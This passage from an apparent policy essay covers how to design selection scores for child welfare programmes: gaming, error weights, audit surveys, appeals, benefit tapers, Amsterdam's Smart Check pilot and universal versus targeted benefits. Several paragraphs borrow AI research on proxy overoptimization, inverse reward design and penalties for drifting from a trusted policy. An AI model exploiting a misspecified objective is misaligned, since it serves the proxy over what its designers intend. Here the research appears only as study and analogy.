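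The selection calculation therefore applies directly to a welfare office, and so does the warning about large errors. The results about raising a cut-off without limit apply less well, because an office with 200 places has to fill them and so can't keep raising its cut-off. There is also no reason to expect that need follows the curve Gao and colleagues found for language models.

The pressure on a score is much greater once people's money depends on it. Families, clerks and mayors then look for actions that improve the score, and they have far more actions to choose from than the office has rules. In Colombia, one such action was to give 45,000 people the same answers. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's swap argument applies here too, as it does to the childcare worker paid for weight gain, but less strongly than to software, because most workers would stop long before the children had no play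 at all.

The two settings also differ in what happens if nobody optimizes. Marklund and colleagues assume that doing nothing or acting at random is safe, and that the danger comes from competence. That may be true of a powerful AI system, but in a district with many malnourished children, a programme that picks at random leaves most of them untreated, and some will die. An argument for limiting how hard an AI system optimizes is therefore a weak reason to choose children carelessly, but a stronger reason to avoid large rewards and penalties for staff.

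Laidlaw and colleagues' base policy is probably the most useful idea for a ministry. A survey shows how a score relates to need under today's rules and today's behaviour, so it is a better guide to small changes than to large ones. The mathematical guarantee doesn't apply, since no ministry can measure how far a whole society has moved from its old behaviour. But a ministry can change a cut-off or a payment in a few districts and examine the children there before extending the change.

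El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated 100,000 algorithms for recommending content and scored them with a measure that underestimated how much the recommendations would change a user's tastes. The measure's correlation with the goal was 0.8, higher than most poverty scores' correlation with consumption. The algorithm that did best on the measure scored only 986 on the goal, while the best available algorithm scored 56,539. A ministry comparing five formulas is unlikely to come across a rule that fails this way, but it could easily choose one if it let software search through 100,000 rules that would each change how families behave.

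## Designing an objective that keeps serving the child

Every objective is open to some gaming or error, but a programme can choose one whose mistakes it will notice and can correct before many children go without help. The safeguards needed for this use up money or places in the programme, and people can get around most of them.

### A weight for each missed child

Unlike the American payment error rate, an objective can include the eligible children whom a programme refuses. Designers can do this by stating how bad it is to miss a child in need, compared with the cost of one more place. If *N* is the number of places, *M* the number of children in need whom the programme misses and *w* the weight on each of them, the best cut-off is the one that makes

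*N* + *wM*

as small as possible. The first section's example had 1,000 children, of whom 200 were in need. For the four cut-offs in that example, the weight leads to these choices.

| Weight on a missed child | Best number of places | Children in need missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 to 2.5 | 100 | 130 |
| 2.5 to 4 | 200 | 90 |
| 4 to 15 | 400 | 40 |
| Above 15 | 1,000 | 0 |

If a place costs $300, a weight of 15 means that missing a child in need is as bad as wasting $4,500. A ministry that thinks missing a child is worse than that should either drop this score and help every child, or find a better score.

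Stating the weight takes almost no effort, though it exposes officials to an argument they may prefer to avoid. When the number of places is fixed, using the weight can't get more children admitted, but it can still help a ministry choose between two measures. The weight fails if the agency never looks for the children it misses, because *M* will then appear close to zero.

### A survey that decides nothing

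To find those children, a programme can draw a random sample of all the children in its area, including those it refused and those whose families never applied. People who don't work for the programme then visit the children, measure them and ask how they are doing. The results should not affect any family's eligibility or any worker's pay, or people will have the same reasons to distort the results as they do the score.

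Governments already use such surveys to build poverty scores. Hanna and Olken (2018), in *Universal Basic Incomes versus Targeted Transfers*, explain that the formulas come from data collected for purposes such as research, which gives households no strong reason to lie. But families have to believe they have no such reason, and the Indonesian families who hid their televisions from one of these surveys may not have believed it.

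If a programme misses 45 percent of the children in need, a sample that includes 200 children in need gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 7 percentage points either way. Where a fifth of children are in need, finding 200 of them takes a sample of about 1,000 children. Registration in northern Kenya cost $26 per household. At that rate, visiting 1,000 households would cost $26,000, and careful measurement would add to that.

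An interviewer who finds a starving child must get that child treated. This does little harm to the survey if the interviewer records the measurements first. When interviewers visit only 1,000 of 100,000 children, no family can count on the survey to get their child into the programme. The survey is in greater danger if a minister starts to rank districts by the results, because local officials would then have a reason to find out which homes the interviewers will visit.

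### More than one way in

A second measure can identify children whom the first one misses, as weight-for-height did in Pakistan. Suppose again that 200 of 1,000 children are in need, and that each of two measures flags 60 percent of them and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. If the errors are independent, a programme that admits children flagged by either measure will reach 168 children in need, compared with 120 using one measure. It will also wrongly admit 78 children, compared with 40.

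The second measure helps much less if it misses the same children as the first. Two poverty formulas that treat a concrete floor as a sign of wealth will both reject a family that built a good house before losing its income. Letting families apply for themselves is a more independent route. In Hanna and Olken's experiment in Indonesia, households had to apply in person before taking the proxy means test. Applying took about three hours, and the families selected were about 20 percent poorer than those selected through automatic enrolment, mainly because better-off families didn't bother to apply. Applications can also reach poor families whom interviewers overlooked, but a complicated form will put off parents who struggle to read, so a government that wants a second route should keep sending interviewers too.

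Some places should not depend on a score. A programme with 200 places could fill 180 by score and keep 20 for children who win an appeal or are referred by a nurse or teacher. In the first section's example, only 40 of the second 100 children selected were in need, so reserving the last 20 places would take places from about 8 children in need. The reserve is worthwhile if more than 8 of the 20 children who get those places are in need, and a nurse who has examined the children should be able to identify them that accurately.

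Local politicians may try to fill the reserve with their friends' children, so someone outside the programme should check a sample of the referrals. Appeals also favour parents with time and confidence, so staff should be able to refer a child without waiting for the parents to complain. Appeals are worth offering because they correct some mistakes, but agencies shouldn't expect them to make a system popular. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports that a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly increased benefit recipients' trust in AI decisions.

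### Slopes in place of cliffs

Suppose a family gets $300 a year if it scores 47 or less and nothing if it scores more. An error of one point can then cost the family the whole $300. If the benefit instead falls by $10 a point between 32 and 62, the same error costs $10. A family just above 47 then has much less to gain by hiding a possession to lower its score, but every family between 32 and 62 can gain a little by doing so.

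An inaccurate formula already creates a slope of a kind, as Hanna and Olken show. If *p*(*y*) is the chance that a family with income *y* qualifies and *b* is the benefit, earning more carries an implied tax rate of

−*p*′(*y*)*b*

If an extra $500 of income lowers a family's chance of getting $300 from 70 to 40 percent, the family loses $90 on average, equivalent to an 18 percent tax on the extra income. A more accurate formula makes the chance fall faster near the eligibility cutoff, so it can raise the implied tax there. Agencies that improve a score may therefore need to phase out the payment more gradually.

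British child benefit shows that gradual withdrawal can still be badly designed. From 2013, parents had to repay a growing share of the benefit through a tax charge as one parent's income rose from £50,000 to £60,000. According to *Trends in Child Benefit take-up in the UK since 2008* (Mitton, Vella and colleagues, 2026), a higher-rate taxpayer with three children lost about 65 to 70 percent of each extra pound in that range. In 2024 the government moved the range to £60,000–£80,000, which halved the withdrawal rate. Under the original rule, a family with a single income of £60,001 lost the whole benefit, while a couple who earned £49,999 each kept all of it. Withdrawing the benefit more slowly doesn't fix that, because the charge depends on one parent's income instead of the family's.

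The charge also made many employees file a tax return for the first time. Reducing support in a few steps is simpler to administer than reducing it continuously. Indonesia gives cash to roughly the poorest 7 to 10 percent of households and subsidized health insurance to the poorest 40 percent, so a family just above the cash cutoff still has its insurance. Medical treatment usually can't be tapered, since half a course of therapeutic food may not cure the patient.

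### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam tested Smart Check, a model with many of the safeguards that experts recommend, for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how the city left out nationality, gender and age, chose a type of model that staff could interpret, and consulted outside experts. An advisory council that included benefit recipients told the city to stop. It argued that the model was disproportionate because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent.

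Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* found that more than half of the 3,400 past investigations in the model's training data were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of people. The model flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. If 7 percent was the true share, and the cases were otherwise similar to those in the training data, then by Bayes' rule a score of 0.56 corresponds to a real risk of at most 9 percent. The cut-off was therefore far too low for ordinary applicants.

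The city first ran the model on applications from 2021 and 2022, in a trial with no consequences for the applicants. It wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30 percent more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. The city had defined fairness as wrongly flagging the same share of every group. By another definition, the model was unfair to Dutch citizens, because 40 percent of those it flagged had done nothing that warranted investigation, compared with 33 percent of the non-Dutch applicants it flagged. The city then reweighted the training cases, which nearly closed the gap in the share of each group wrongly flagged.

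In 2023 the city used the new version on nearly 1,600 live applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly better at finding cases that deserved investigation. It also wrongly flagged women 22 percent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than others, reversing the earlier pattern. The city had not checked how the model treated parents. Lighthouse Reports found that the model wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other applicants, and that the new weights had widened this gap.

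Some of the reversal may have been due to chance. If half of the applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 14 percent of the men and 17 percent of the women, the 3-point gap would have a 95 percent margin of error of about 3.5 points. Even so, the model failed at its main purpose, because it increased investigations without finding errors more reliably.

Amsterdam stopped the pilot in November 2023, after spending an estimated €500,000 plus €35,000 for a consultant. That is very little compared with the compensation for the childcare benefits scandal. The pilot's manager wanted about 12 more months to improve the model, and someone can nearly always make a reasonable case for more time. The city had announced that it would determine after the pilot whether the new method was better for residents, but a specific figure would have left less room for argument than "better".

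A children's programme might decide in advance to stop using a score if more than 10 percent of a sample of refused children turn out to be entitled. If the true share is 15 percent, a sample of 300 will trigger the rule about 99 percent of the time, but a sample of 30 will miss the problem about a third of the time. The programme therefore has to set the sample size as well as the limit. It also has to give the decision to someone who did not build the score, and it needs to know how well whatever replaces the score performs. Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers, although its own analysis had found that they wrongly investigated women and Dutch applicants more often than other applicants.

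### Methods from AI research

Amsterdam's model failed partly because it met applicants unlike those in its training data. A method called *inverse reward design*, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and other AI researchers proposed in 2017, deals with a similar problem. The system treats its stated objective as evidence of what the designer wants, and assumes that the designer chose it because it worked well in the situations the designer had in mind. In symbols,

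P(goal | objective, situations) ∝ P(objective | goal, situations) × P(goal)

The first term on the right is large if the objective would have led to good results for that goal in those situations.

A designer who has worked only with children without oedema (swelling caused by excess fluid) might reward weight gain. That choice would make equal sense whether the designer wanted healthy growth or simply more weight. If a child then gains weight from oedema, the gain meets the second goal but not the first. In that case, a cautious system would avoid a plan that serves only one of the two possible goals, or ask a person.

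This works only if the system has information about which situations the designer considered, and if its list of possible goals includes the right one. A system that doesn't distinguish fluid from flesh can't represent uncertainty about which the designer meant. A ministry can apply the idea without the mathematics by recording which children a score was built for and referring any others to a member of staff.

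*Optimizing against the worst plausible objective* is more cautious. The system lists the goals its designer might have and chooses the plan whose worst result across them is best. Suppose one plan scores 10 under one goal and 0 under another, while a second plan scores 4 under both. The system chooses the second plan, even if the two goals are equally likely and the first plan is better on average. The method assumes that the real goal is on the list and that scores under different goals are comparable. It can also give a far-fetched goal as much influence as a likely one, so a long list may make every useful plan look unacceptable.

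A programme can also choose its cut-off to protect the group it would harm most. In Bong's model, one group can fake up to 0.90 points of benefit and the other up to 0.35. Suppose the second group makes up 80 percent of the population, and people in both groups are spread evenly around the cut-offs. The cut-off that maximizes total benefit is then the average of those two amounts weighted by group size, or 0.46. The cut-off that minimizes the worse-hit group's loss is 0.625. Its calculation doesn't depend on group size, so it excludes more people from the large group to reduce the average loss in the small one.

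The last method is the *penalty for moving far from a trusted policy* described in the previous section. It assumes that current practice is tolerable and that the score is a good guide to small changes to it. If the current policy misses 80 percent of severe cases, as the tape did in Tando Allah Yar, staying close to it would be a mistake.

Examining children is still necessary with all of these methods. It is also necessary when designers adjust a score's weights to account for gaming, because the adjustment helps only with the kinds of gaming they anticipated.

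### When a better score is worth buying

A programme that misses too many children can improve its score or pay for more places. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, compare the two using the *prediction-access ratio*, which is the gain from slightly more places divided by the gain from slightly better prediction. They measure gain as the increase in the share of people in need whom the programme finds, and prediction by *R*². More places are the better buy if

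cost of more places / cost of better prediction < prediction-access ratio

Under normal distributions, the ratio is provably at least 1 for formulas with an *R*² between 0.15 and 0.85 and target groups of 3 to 50 percent of the population, as long as there are no more places than people in need. Better prediction matters most when a score explains almost nothing, or when it is nearly perfect and there are exactly enough places, but most poverty scores are between these extremes.

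A ratio above 1 doesn't settle whether to add places or improve the score, because a point of capacity and a point of *R*² have different prices. Suppose a score has an *R*² of 0.5, a fifth of families are in need, and there are places for a fifth. By the ratio's formula, places for another 1 percent of families would find about 1.8 percent more of those in need, while raising *R*² by one point would find about 0.5 percent more, a ratio of about 3.5. With 100,000 families and places at $300, the extra places would cost $300,000, so one more point of *R*² is worth buying if it costs less than about $87,000. With a million families, the limit would be about $870,000. Large programmes can therefore justify spending more on improving a score, unless the improvement requires a longer interview with every family.

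The researchers tested their theory on German records covering 274,515 jobseekers. Their model explained 15 percent of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed. About 15 percent of unemployment spells lasted more than a year, and the employment office would have to screen about 40 percent of jobseekers to find three-quarters of these long spells. A decision tree simple enough to fit on one sheet of paper found only 1 to 8 percent fewer of them than the complex model. This is a good argument for giving a children's programme a rule that staff and parents can check by hand.

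Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues do not count any harm when a programme selects someone who isn't in need. That is reasonable for an offer of advice, but not for a fraud investigation. It is also a poor fit for a children's programme if places are scarce.

Suppose a new model costs $200,000 and reaches 100 more children in need, or $2,000 per child. Adding 500 places at $300 each would cost $150,000 and reach 80 more, or $1,875 per child. Adding places looks slightly cheaper per child, but two other facts could matter more than the $125 difference.

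The places also help 420 children who aren't in need, while the model takes places away from 100 such children. If helping one of them is worth a tenth as much as helping a child in need, the places do as much good as helping 122 children in need, at $1,230 each, and the model does as much good as helping 90, at about $2,220 each. The comparison also depends on how long each purchase lasts. If the model stays accurate for three years but the programme has to pay for the places every year, the model's cost falls to about $740 per child per year, while the places still cost $1,230. The better purchase therefore depends largely on how soon the score will go out of date.

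Programmes can also improve prediction by interviewing more households, since a formula can't select a family it has no data on. In *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026) simulated this with survey data on 4,694 Ethiopian households. An interview cost $13 and a transfer $100, adjusted for local prices. They started with a programme that had data on 20 percent of households and paid 5 percent of them.

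When they counted only how many poor households the programme reached, this balance was about right, and extra money should have gone to both interviews and transfers. When they gave more weight to poorer households, by setting the *ρ* described earlier to 3, the programme should have spent more on interviews and less on transfers. The families and prices were the same in both cases, so a ministry that hasn't stated its weights can't tell which of the two to spend more on.

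### Giving the benefit to every child

The remaining option is to drop the score. Hanna and Olken make the strongest case against dropping it in countries with a fixed budget. They built poverty formulas on half of the households in national surveys from Indonesia and Peru and tested them on the other half. They then varied how many households shared the same budget and added up the value of the money to everyone, again with *ρ* at 3.

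The best programmes were narrow, covering 19 percent of the population in Indonesia and 18 percent in Peru. A universal payment did far worse because each family got so little. Dropping the targeting score saved hardly any money, since targeting cost only 0.8 percent of the budget in Indonesia and 1.7 percent in Peru. Neither government could easily tax the payment back from better-off families, because roughly four-fifths or more of workers earned too little to pay income tax.

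These "best" programmes missed 58 percent of the target group in Indonesia and 52 percent in Peru. They still rank best because they concentrate money on the poorest, and the calculation counts no extra harm when an eligible family is refused. It also leaves out gaming, families who don't claim, and changes in income after the survey. Under moderately generous cut-offs, a household got a different decision from similarly poor households roughly 30 percent of the time in Indonesia and 20 percent in Peru. A designer who counts wrongful exclusion as a separate harm would choose a broader programme, though not necessarily a universal one.

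A universal benefit needs a larger budget than a targeted one to give poor children as much money in total. If the 1,000 children in the earlier example share $60,000 equally, the 200 in need get $12,000 between them. Using the score to fill 200 places would get them $33,000, so the universal budget would have to be 2.75 times as large to match it. But the universal benefit would reach all 200, including the 90 who get nothing when the score is used.

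The gap is much smaller if the goal is to reach undernourished children. In the African surveys described earlier, the poorest fifth of households contained 23.5 percent of young children and 29 percent of the stunted ones. A benefit for every young child would therefore need a budget only about 23 percent larger to give stunted children as much money as a benefit limited to the poorest fifth. This makes Hanna and Olken's case weak for reaching undernourished children, though it is still strong for fighting household poverty.

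Supporters of universal benefits say voters will pay for a larger budget if their own children benefit. UNICEF's *Universal child benefits critical in reducing poverty* makes this argument and adds that universal benefits help remove stigma. Hanna and Olken accept that universal benefits may have greater political support, but their simulation holds the budget fixed. British experience gives some reason to doubt the argument, because the government began a three-year freeze of child benefit in 2011, when every family could still receive it in full.

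The British change of 2013 also shows how take-up can fall when a universal benefit becomes a targeted one. Mitton and colleagues estimated take-up by using a tax and benefit model to identify eligible families in a national survey, then checking how many reported receiving the money. About 96 percent of eligible families received it before the income charge, 91 percent just after, and 81 percent in 2023. Among higher-income families, take-up fell from 92 to 54 percent in 2013.

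Take-up also fell among families whose incomes were too low for the charge. By 2023, the benefit reached only 80 percent of those with one child, 85 percent of those with two and 88 percent of those with three or more. Those who didn't receive it missed out on about £1.77 billion that year. In interviews for the tax authority, some parents said they had assumed they earned too much, and others feared having to pay money back. Mitton and colleagues put more weight on confusion and paperwork than on stigma, which they think played a limited role because the income limit was so high.

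The study can't prove that the charge caused the decline. Inflation was also reducing the benefit's value, and adjusting for this shrinks the estimated fall from 2008 to 2023 by about a fifth. Some survey respondents may have forgotten to report the money. Non-claimants were also better off on average, with 56 percent in the top quarter by income over the whole period, compared with 32.5 percent of claimants. The study is still good evidence that a government shouldn't assume a new income limit will affect only the families above it.

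Mongolia has tried both universal and targeted child benefits. The consultancy Development Pathways, which argues for universal benefits, reports that the country's universal Child Money Programme missed less than 4 percent of children, while most schemes for poor children in middle-income countries miss more than half of the children they are meant for. It also reports that the International Monetary Fund withheld loans until Mongolia agreed to limit the benefit to 60 percent of children. The government later restored it to all children, which UNICEF welcomed in *Child money for every child* because it avoids stigma. Domestic support may have helped to restore the universal benefit, but it had not been enough to stop the IMF from getting it restricted.

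A government that can't afford a useful sum for every child could start with all children under two. Age is much harder to fake than poverty, and a family doesn't lose the benefit by earning more. But it would give some money to rich families and nothing to a hungry five-year-old, so clinics would still have to measure older children and treat those who need it. The benefit would also depend on birth registration. Most of the children Mongolia's universal programme missed were babies whose families enrolled them late, and hospitals could prevent many of those delays by enrolling babies before they go home.
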